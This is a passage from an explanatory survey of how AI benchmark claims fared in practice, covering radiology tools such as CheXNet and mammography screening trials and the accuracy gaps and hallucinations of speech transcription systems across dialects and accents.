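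Accuracy rankings may also fail to help when engineers adapt a system to a new task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, retrained 19 ImageNet models for six practical tasks, such as identifying diseased cassava leaves. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, a ten-point increase in ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of half a point or less on four of the tasks, and of 1.1 and 2.9 points on the other two. On several tasks, changes such as using more varied training images helped more than using a better ImageNet model, so there was still room for improvement.

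Even if one model stays ahead of another on new material, its lead may be too small to matter to a buyer. Taori and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where one model falls from 80% to 75% on new material and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still ahead, but by one point instead of ten, which might not justify a higher price. A buyer could use a benchmark score to predict a new system's accuracy on its own kind of material if it had the trend line relating the two. But someone must already have tested several systems on that material to draw the line.

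## Radiology: tests at other hospitals, clinical trials and routine use

In November 2017, a Stanford University group announced CheXNet, a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Andrew Ng, who led the group, wrote on Twitter that the program could now diagnose pneumonia from X-rays better than radiologists. His post began, "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?" (BigDATAwire, 2017). A month later, he shared a letter from a doctor three years into radiology training who wondered whether to quit, according to Axios' *Should this radiology student quit school?* (2017). Within a year, other researchers had tested the same kind of program at other hospitals.

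### CheXNet and the four radiologists

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, took a network already trained to recognize everyday objects in ImageNet. They retrained it on chest X-rays from a collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For comparison, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labeled 420 other images from the collection.

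The researchers had no independent evidence, such as a CT scan or a laboratory test, of which patients really had pneumonia. They therefore scored each set of labels by how well it agreed with the others, using F1, the measure familiar from SQuAD. For two readers of the same X-rays it is

F1 = 2 × (images both flagged) / (images the first flagged + images the second flagged)

CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387. The difference was barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.084. The best radiologist scored 0.442, slightly above CheXNet.

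The radiologists' average includes their agreement with CheXNet itself. Each radiologist's score is the mean of four comparisons, three with colleagues and one with the program. F1 is the same whichever reader comes first, so if R is the average agreement between two radiologists,

0.387 = ¼ × 0.435 + ¾ × R

which gives R ≈ 0.371. CheXNet's labels were thus closer to a typical Stanford radiologist's than a colleague's were. That is decent evidence that the program had learned to read X-rays roughly as radiologists do. It can't show that the program was right more often, because a reader whose judgments fall in the middle of a scattered group will agree with most of its members even when the group is wrong.

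Stanford's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), said that CheXNet had outperformed all four radiologists individually, meaning that it agreed more often with a majority vote. The Stanford ML Group's project page describes such a rule, under which the majority vote of the other three radiologists counted as the correct answer. HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now?*, a January 2018 discussion by radiologists, notes that the CheXNet paper went through three revisions. Under the rule in the revised paper, one of the four radiologists scored higher than CheXNet.

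Everyone in the test saw only front-view X-rays and had no patient history. Rajpurkar's team acknowledged that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view, and that radiologists do worse without a history. "Diagnose" was also too strong a word for what the test had measured. Practical Patient Care explains that doctors diagnose pneumonia from several kinds of information, including the X-ray, and that the paper had claimed only to detect signs of it on the image.

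The same group ran a better test a year later, reported in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018). Three specialists in chest imaging set the reference labels by majority vote, and nine other radiologists competed with a successor program, CheXNeXt. The researchers measured both by AUC, the chance that a radiologist or program ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

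On pneumonia, the program scored 0.851 and the radiologists 0.823, a difference well within the margin of error. Of 14 findings, the program was significantly better on one, a partly collapsed lung, and significantly worse on three. The largest gap was on emphysema, where it scored 0.704 and the radiologists 0.911. It labeled the 420 images in a minute and a half, while the radiologists took four hours on average. The same team had claimed superiority on pneumonia a year earlier, and now reported rough equality on images from the same single source.

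### What the labels meant

Software had extracted the training labels for the NIH images from radiologists' written reports. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), an audit by the radiologist Oakden-Rayner, found that only about 50% to 60% of the images labeled as pneumonia showed it. About 80% of those labeled as pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it, showed a patient who already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. A program could do well on such images by recognizing the tube, but miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the surgical ink beside skin lesions.

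The figure of 50% to 60% is uncertain too, because only one radiologist did the audit and the CheXNet test shows how much radiologists disagree about pneumonia. But Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* also reports problems with the accuracy and medical meaning of these labels. One problem is that a report may mention pneumonia either because it is visible on the X-ray or because the patient has a fever and a cough.

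The bad labels affected CheXNet's training more than its comparison with the radiologists, because the radiologists had relabeled the 420 test images. A network can learn a lot from labels that are often wrong, unless the errors follow a pattern that it can also learn.

Ng was more careful with his next result. According to Synced (2018), the text accompanying his group's May 2018 announcement of a model for bone X-rays said that the model did worse than the best radiologist on elbows, forearms, hands, upper arms and shoulders. The biologist Lior Pachter promptly pointed out the contrast with the CheXNet post.

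### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on data from hospitals that hadn't supplied its training data, which is called external validation. They used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

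| Training data | New images, same source (AUC) | Other hospitals (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

All five results at other hospitals were lower, three of them significantly. The two drops in Indiana for the models trained at one site could be chance, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so these results are weak evidence that the models' performance was stable.

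The 0.931 in the last row would have made the best headline, but it is the least trustworthy number in the table. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so anyone who could tell which hospital an X-ray came from could guess well without looking at the lungs. A reader could simply rank every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH, so this ranking would correctly order about 73% of random pairs of one pneumonia image and one other image. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. This gives an AUC of about 0.86 without any medical knowledge, and the researchers measured 0.861 for this ranking on their test images.

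A version of the network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The clues included the markers that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right. When the researchers tested the combined model on each hospital's images separately, so that knowing the hospital no longer helped, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the AUCs of the models trained on one hospital's images alone.

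To check this explanation, Zech's team assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on data from those hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times as much pneumonia as the other, the model's score rose on their data and fell in Indiana. A developer who added the second hospital to improve the program would have seen a higher score even though the program performed worse elsewhere.

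A model's score can also differ between groups of patients at the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of patients from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. Retraining a model on identical data can also change its predictions for individual patients. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained CheXNet 50 times, changing only the order of the training images, and found that predictions for the same X-ray varied substantially between versions.

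### How few comparisons went further

CheXNet was unusual mainly for its publicity. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) reviewed 82 studies of medical imaging. Only 25 validated their results on outside data, and only 14 of those tested the software and the clinicians on the same sample. In these 14, the software detected 87.0% of disease cases and correctly cleared 92.5% of healthy ones, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the clinicians. The review used the most accurate result from each study, so these are best-case figures. Still, the stricter studies supported the idea that software could read some images about as well as clinicians do in a test.

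In the BMJ in 2020, Myura Nagendran and colleagues examined how many such comparisons resembled medical practice. Of 81 non-randomized studies, nine were prospective, meaning the researchers collected cases as they arrived instead of using old files, and six of those nine took place in a real clinic. The typical study compared the software with four experts, as CheXNet's had. 61 abstracts reported that the software did at least as well as clinicians, but only 31 papers stated that more prospective research was needed. A broader review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covers 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, most of which did not compare software with doctors. It found that 98% were retrospective and 77 papers had external validation.

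In the first nine months of 2020, researchers rushed to build models that could diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. A systematic review started from 2,212 papers, kept 62 after checking their quality, and concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Some teams had compared adults who had COVID-19 with children aged one to five who didn't, so a model could score well by distinguishing adults from children without detecting the disease.

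That verdict concerns methods and reporting as much as performance. The reviewers did not test the 62 models in hospitals, and a few might have worked. But a hospital could not have known which ones, and many of the papers had reported excellent accuracy.

### An earlier promise in mammography

American radiologists had already been through one cycle of high expectations. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, a breast X-ray, for the radiologist to look at again. In a 2001 study of 12,860 women at one breast center, radiologists read each mammogram first without the software and then with its marks, which raised the number of cancers they found from 41 to 49, an increase of 19.5%. Medicare began to pay extra for using the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of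 Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Larger studies of ordinary practice found no such benefit. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine on 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, without a clear gain in cancers caught. Defenders could reply that these were early products and the radiologists were still learning to use them.

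That reply became hard to defend in 2015, when Constance Lehman and colleagues published an analysis of 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without caught fewer cancers when they used it. The study was observational, so the women in the two groups may have differed, but a benefit close to 19.5% should have been visible in a sample this large.

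The 2001 study measured what happened when a radiologist made a complete first reading and then took a second look. In a busy practice, a radiologist may read less carefully when expecting a program to point things out, or may get used to dismissing its marks, since nearly all of them are false alarms. The US health system paid an estimated $400 million or more a year for the software for over a decade before it was clear how well it worked in routine use.

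### MASAI and PRAIM

European screening programs provide better evidence about the newer software, which learns from large numbers of mammograms. In many of them, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although the vast majority of women have no cancer. Yao and Chae (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that the second reading catches more cancers but doubles the work, and that many regions are short of breast radiologists.

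MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists in this group could see the score and the software's marks.

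PRAIM, a German study, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites from 2021 to 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI system. The system labeled clearly unsuspicious mammograms as normal and displayed a warning if a radiologist was about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who received AI-supported reading | Chance decided | Radiologists decided |
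| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| False alarms or recalls, with and without AI | 1.5% and 1.4% of women had a false alarm | 3.7% and 3.8% of women were recalled |
| Effect on work | 44% fewer readings | 43% less time on mammograms labeled normal |

The two results support each other because the studies have different weaknesses. In PRAIM, radiologists might have chosen to use the AI system for particular kinds of mammogram, and the researchers could correct for this only statistically. MASAI avoided this problem through random assignment, but it took place in one part of Sweden with experienced readers. PRAIM's 119 radiologists worked under ordinary conditions and used a different AI product.

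Finding more cancers does not always help women, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those only does damage. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. MASAI's final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, show 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse on this measure than reading by two radiologists, but it did not establish whether AI-supported reading was better.

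Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, 53 of them invasive and 23 still confined to where they began. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within about two years, the other group should have had 76 more interval cancers. It had 11 more, and the margin of error extends only to about 33. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light later or never. Radiologists may have found them at an earlier, more treatable stage, or they may have found cancers that would never have caused harm. It will take years of further screening to tell.

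In both studies at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so neither shows what the software would do alone. In PRAIM, the software's warnings led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers on mammograms that a radiologist had been about to clear, while radiologists found 20 cancers on mammograms that the software had labeled normal. Neither study measured deaths. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so clinics there can't expect to save 44% of their readings by dropping a second reader.

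Researchers are now considering larger cuts in radiologists' reading. Yao and Chae describe an analysis of 30,724 past examinations from Norway's screening program, in which sending only high-risk cases to radiologists could have reduced their reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Replacing one of two readers reduces reading by at most 50%, so a 70% reduction means that no radiologist would look at many of the examinations. Because the analysis used past examinations, it can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only suspicious cases.

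### How radiologists use the advice

MASAI changed who read which mammogram, whereas an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, first published in 2023, suggests that simply showing radiologists an AI system's predictions can accomplish very little. They had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without the predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The system alone was more accurate than roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, but seeing the patient's history did.

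The system's predictions helped radiologists when its confidence was high and hurt their accuracy when it was low, a difference that the average result conceals. Agarwal's team compared the radiologists' answers with what someone combining the evidence correctly would have concluded, and found two mistakes. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image and tended to be wrong on the same cases. Given these mistakes, the team calculated that a hospital would usually do best to assign a case to either the software or a radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist using the software.

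The participants read the X-rays remotely for an experiment and had little time to learn the system, so daily users may do better. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, had led the work on CheXNet. Lai and Tan saw similar underweighting with hotel reviews, where people also followed a better model too seldom, though there the advice at least raised their accuracy.

In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, another of CheXNet's creators, says that programs for detection and for sorting urgent cases "can slow radiology down" because someone has to determine which of their findings are false. He is more positive about software that drafts the written report. One company that sells such software estimates that it saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. The famous comparisons with radiologists had not tested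 report writing.

### Cleared tools and tools in use

By September 2026 the FDA had cleared more than 1,500 AI algorithms for sale, most of them for medical imaging, according to Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026). For most of them, the company had to show that its product was about as safe and effective as one already on the market, which requires much less evidence than a trial like MASAI provides.

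Figures on use are scarcer and don't agree well. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only two kinds of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims, those for assessing coronary artery disease (67,306) and diabetic eye disease (15,097). Claims miss most imaging software, because hospitals usually can't bill for it separately. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% of 572 respondents said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018. Members interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, and someone who used one tool once a month could answer yes. So many radiologists work with some AI, but the typical cleared product may get little use.

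One reason, according to the article on "AI sprawl", is that a radiologist reading a single chest scan may get results from one tool in the image archive, another in a separate list and a third behind its own login, each with its own definition of urgent. The company founder who describes this sells a platform to fix it, so he has an interest in exaggerating the problem. But a hospital could not have foreseen the problem from the three tools' accuracy figures.

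### General-purpose models

Hospitals can now also consider general-purpose models such as chatbots, which accept images but weren't built for radiology. In September 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues released Radiology's Last Exam, a test of 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%.

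With 50 cases, the margin of error on that score is about 14 points either way, so the model was roughly level with the trainees and clearly behind the qualified radiologists. Scores rose 21 points in two months, and newer models have since replaced both of the models tested, so a score from late 2025 is a poor guide to what is available at the end of 2026. The test also consists of hard cases with a diagnosis to find, while most of a radiologist's images are easier and many show nothing wrong. It therefore doesn't measure how often a model would raise false alarms in routine work.

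### Accreditation in 2026

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for American radiologists, has begun to assess how hospitals use AI instead of relying on what AI makers report. In Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*, ACR leaders explain that a product can perform differently in real use than in tests before it goes on sale. The ACR approved its first practice guidelines for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting and on December 1 announced an accreditation program based on them.

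Ten sites will begin piloting the ACR's AI accreditation program for radiology facilities in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Assessors will look at how a facility chooses its software, tests it locally before relying on it, trains its staff and monitors performance afterward. Each facility must keep an inventory of the AI it uses. Local testing addresses the problem shown in Zech's results, since a hospital that had tried the combined pneumonia model on its own X-rays could have discovered the drop in performance before any patient was affected.

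The American College of Radiology's website also has a calculator that predicts how a commercial product will perform at a hospital, given how common the disease is among its patients. A commercial pneumonia detector shows why this is useful. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, it caught 95.4% of cases among 948 emergency patients who were short of breath, and 80.2% of its alarms were correct. Those percentages, together with a specificity of 66.0%, imply that about 59% of the patients had signs of pneumonia. If only 5% of a clinic's patients had such signs, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 13% of its alarms would be correct.

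It is too early to know whether accreditation improves care, and so far few hospitals take part in the monitoring it depends on. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined an earlier voluntary program, but only four systems were fully connected to the college's registry. The registry tracks whether a product's performance changes with a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

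### Level, timing and kind

People who believed CheXNet had overtaken radiologists overestimated it. On a better test, its successor was about as good as radiologists at spotting pneumonia and worse at some other tasks, and programs of this type lost accuracy at other hospitals. Medicare's decision to pay for computer-aided mammography also rested on an overestimate, which cost more because the promised gain was close to zero in practice.

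Hinton's expectation that AI would read images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, looks more like an error of timing, at least for mammograms. The MASAI trial was enrolling its first participants five years after he spoke, and its final results came out just before the ten years were up. In the trial, software and radiologists together found more cancers than two radiologists did, which is less than he predicted but far more than the record of computer-aided detection gave reason to expect.

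The most common early belief, that a program which matched a radiologist on a test could take a radiologist's place, rested on a mistaken view of the work. People who held it assumed that radiologists' work consisted of labeling separate images, and that a more accurate program would either replace radiologists or improve their readings. In Agarwal's experiment, a system more accurate than most radiologists did not improve their readings. The benefit in MASAI came with a new division of labor, in which the software determined how much human attention each mammogram received.

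Distrust could also have done harm. A screening program that had read Lehman's study in 2015 had good reason to distrust the next generation of software. If it still distrusted the software after the Swedish and German results, it would have kept paying for a second reading of nearly every mammogram and found about one fewer cancer per 1,000 women than it would have with the software.

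## Speech transcription: audits by dialect, accent and speech condition

In 2020, less than four years after Microsoft announced human parity in transcribing telephone calls between strangers, Koenecke and colleagues published an audit of commercial transcription services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The audit used recorded interviews from two collections made by linguists. One has Black speakers from Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. The other has white speakers from Sacramento and from Humboldt County, a rural part of northern California.

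The team cut the interviews into excerpts of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. They then matched excerpts across the two collections by length and by the speaker's age and gender. This left 2,141 excerpts from 73 Black speakers and the same number from 42 white speakers, 19.8 hours in all.

The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five services had a higher rate for Black speakers. Microsoft's service had the lowest error rates, 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

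The average error rates don't show how often a transcript was useless. The error rate was above 50% for 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

To find out why the services made more errors with Black speakers, Koenecke's team examined the two main parts of a speech recognizer, the acoustic model, which links sounds to words, and the language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. The language model did not seem to be the cause. The services' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words that either group used, and the Black speakers' words were slightly easier for three publicly available language models to predict. The team then found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. The five services' average error rate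 on these phrases was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Since the words were the same, the difference had to come from the sound.

The gap also varied with dialect. African American English is a family of dialects with its own regular grammar and pronunciation, and Black Americans vary widely in how much they use it. A linguist counted its features in 150 excerpts and found 0.19 per word in Princeville, 0.09 in Washington and 0.05 in Rochester. Median error rates followed the same order, at 38%, 31% and 20%. Rochester's rate was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

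### Tape, place and dialect

Comparing identical phrases rules out vocabulary and grammar as the cause, but not poor recording quality, because the phrases came from the same interviews as the rest of the speech. The Princeville interviews date from 2004 and are on cassette tape, while all the others are digital. Koenecke and colleagues noted this difference and thought it unlikely to affect the main result.

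Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, used OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper to test how the recordings themselves affect error rates. Whisper's error rate was 56% on the Princeville interviews, about twice its rate on interviews from nearby Georgia. It was 29% on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville from a documentary film made with professional equipment. Where a recording comes from determines both its dialect and its sound quality, so a comparison by place mixes the effects of the two. They call this problem "confounding by provenance".

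The comparison with the film is striking but confounded. Filmmakers choose people who speak well on camera and cut what is hard to follow. Whisper was trained on audio from the internet, and the film is on YouTube, so it might have been in the training data. Li's team also found that the Princeville speakers' language differed more from that of the other places than those places differed from one another, so dialect could still explain part of the 56%.

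The challenge is weaker against the 2020 audit as a whole. Even without Princeville, the audit includes the Washington interviews, which linguists recorded digitally in 2016. Their median error rate of 31% is well above the rates in California. But the California interviews come from a different region, and a regional accent could affect error rates as much as an ethnic one.

Two later studies controlled for more of this. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial services in 2022 on recordings of people from the Pacific Northwest, all made under the same conditions. *It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) used Whisper on online mathematics lessons by 18 Black and 16 white tutors who worked for the same organization. It matched the utterances for length, background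 noise, and the tutors' pronouns and approximate age.

| Study | Controlled for | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Extra errors for Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Age, gender, length | 35% | 19% | 84% |
| Scott and colleagues | Region, equipment, words spoken | 20% | 15% | 33% |
| Ezema and colleagues | Age, pronouns, length, noise | 48% | 39% | 23% |

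The gap shrinks with better controls but does not disappear. Neither later study is strong enough to establish its size. Scott's team had only four speakers from each group, who read single words in a fixed sentence, and IBM's service made as many errors for white speakers as for Black speakers. The tutors were mostly recent college graduates at work, who may have used less dialect than people chatting with an interviewer at home. The studies also tested different systems. It seems safe to say that the 16-point gap found in 2020 came partly from where and how the interviews were recorded and partly from a real difference between speakers.

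### From 5.9% to 35%

The error rate for Black speakers in the 2020 audit was 29 points higher than the 2016 headline rate of 5.9%. White speakers' rate was also about 13 points above the headline rate, so African American English can't explain that part of the increase. It must come from some mixture of recording conditions, ways of talking, and the difference between a research system and a commercial product. Nobody ran Microsoft's 2016 system on the audit's interviews, so we don't know how much each factor contributed. The other 16 points are the gap between Black and white speakers.

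The Switchboard telephone test was unlikely to expose errors caused by the grammar of African American English, because errors on rare kinds of speech hardly change an average. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reports a 2022 finding by Martin that common grammatical features of the dialect, such as "ain't", were infrequent in Switchboard and in other recordings that developers use to train and test speech recognizers.

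Word error rate (WER) contributed less to this gap, and it can also make a system look worse than it is. If someone says "on the on the rise" and the system writes "on the rise", the WER is 40%, though many readers would prefer the shorter version. When Li's team compared meanings with software, 247 of 766 utterances with error rates above 80% had transcripts at least moderately similar in meaning to what the speaker had said. The claim "as well as a person" therefore misled mainly because it left out who was speaking and how the recording was made. A company transcribing phone calls between strangers similar to the test speakers would have been less misled than one transcribing oral histories.

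### Newer systems, group by group

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely downloadable models. All nine have error rates between 1.5% and 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks. The paper also tested them on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of prompts, so differences in error rates between groups mostly reflect how voices sound on a phone rather than which words people choose. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on every model.

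| Model | Everyone (%) | White speakers (%) | Black speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 32.2 | 26.3 | 41.6 |
| Whisper-small | 11.5 | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.6 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.7 | 2.8 | 8.5 |

Whisper-large-v3 has nearly the same error rate for Black and white speakers, and the remaining difference is within the margin of error. Qwen3-ASR makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, but it makes fewer errors than Whisper for both groups, so it would serve a Black customer better. Equal error rates are worth having, but they don't give a customer an accurate transcript if both rates are high.

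Factors other than dialect also affect these error rates. Whisper-large-v3's error rate was 3.3% for Asian speakers and nearly three times that for white speakers, and accent is unlikely to explain the difference. Speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group on that model and the lowest on Qwen3-ASR. The groups may have differed in their phones, their surroundings or how carefully they read.

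A newer or larger model can also be worse for a particular accent. On recordings of people with Indian accents, the middle-sized Whisper model had an error rate of 13.2% and Whisper-large-v3 had 19.0%, although the large model was better overall. Qwen3-ASR's rate on the same recordings was 7.8%. Half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on these recordings were added words. Some were loops of a repeated phrase, and a few were new sentences. For example, it transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as advice to "go and see what happens".

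Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues looked for a trend over time in *Connecting the Dots* (2026). They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings that cover second-language accents and accents of the British Isles, but not African American English. For each set, they compared a standard accent, American or southern English, with the accent that had the most errors on average. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points across the sets.

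The gap shrank significantly over the years on only two of the eight sets. On one of those, which compares southern English with Irish speakers, it grew again with each of the last few releases. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.5 to count as significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate improvement on the other six. The results show that nobody should count on the gap closing by itself, but they don't establish that it isn't closing.

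The paper's most dramatic figure is a 65-point rise in the error rate for speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda, between a version of Whisper and the next system in the series, MMS. A different company, Meta, had built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, so no Whisper customer received it as an update. But a buyer who assumed that a newer system from a famous laboratory must be at least as good would have been unpleasantly surprised, and could not have learned of the problem from the developers' own tests. Of the 61 benchmark results that Metzger's team counted in the systems' technical reports, only 12 came from tests designed to include a range of accents, and none of those 12 were for MMS.

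### Attempts to close the gap

Developers can narrow these gaps. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, by Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon, describes finding groups of speakers whom a system served badly and then aiming improvements at them. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that extra training on speech that a program had identified as African American English cut the relative disparity by 38.9%, although errors on the dialect fell by only 7.7%. Ezema's team trained Whisper further on equal amounts of speech from Black and white tutors. On one set of lessons, errors fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors.

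Such training may not help with other material. After Li's team trained Whisper on interviews with African American speakers, the model improved on similar interviews, but its error rate on the Princeville film rose from 29% to 82%. Larger models do not reliably solve the problem either. Mojarad and Tang studied sentences such as "She happy", in which African American English regularly leaves out "is". Bigger or better-trained versions of the same models made fewer errors overall, but the harm to accuracy from the missing verb did not consistently shrink.

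### Sentences nobody said

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences that aren't in the recording. Koenecke and four other researchers studied this in *Careless Whisper* (2024) using AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, and about 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions (roughly 50 clips) harmful because they described violence, included made-up facts about people or implied a false authority.

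Invented text was more common in transcripts of speakers with long pauses, a symptom of aphasia. People who speak haltingly are therefore more likely to have a transcript include things they never said, and they may also find it harder to notice and correct these errors.

Here the metric itself is at fault, because word error rate (WER) gives little weight to invented sentences. If each clip contains 20 words and one transcript in 100 includes an invented ten-word sentence, the invention adds ten errors per 2,000 spoken words, or 0.5 percentage points of WER. A buyer comparing systems at 5.0% and 5.5% would probably ignore the difference, even if it consisted entirely of words that patients never said.

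WER is undefined for a recording with no speech, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on such sounds. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the large-v3 model produced text for 40.3% of them, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 86.9% for the same model on a different collection of sounds. The rate evidently depends heavily on the sounds and their length, so neither figure predicts how often the model would produce text from the background noise in a particular clinic.

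Hospitals were using Whisper by the time the aphasia study appeared. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe conversations with patients. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla said it knew the tool could invent text and was working on the problem, but the tool deleted the original audio. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) suggests that reviewers can usually recognize and remove invented text. That is plausible for a subtitle that appears during a silence, but a doctor who reads a believable sentence about a medicine cannot check it once the recording is gone.

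How often the hospital tool invented text is unknown. The 1% rate can't be assumed to apply, because doctors' consultations differ from interviews with people who have aphasia and Nabla had adapted the model. Injury to patients is inferred from the kind of errors Whisper makes; these studies did not observe it.

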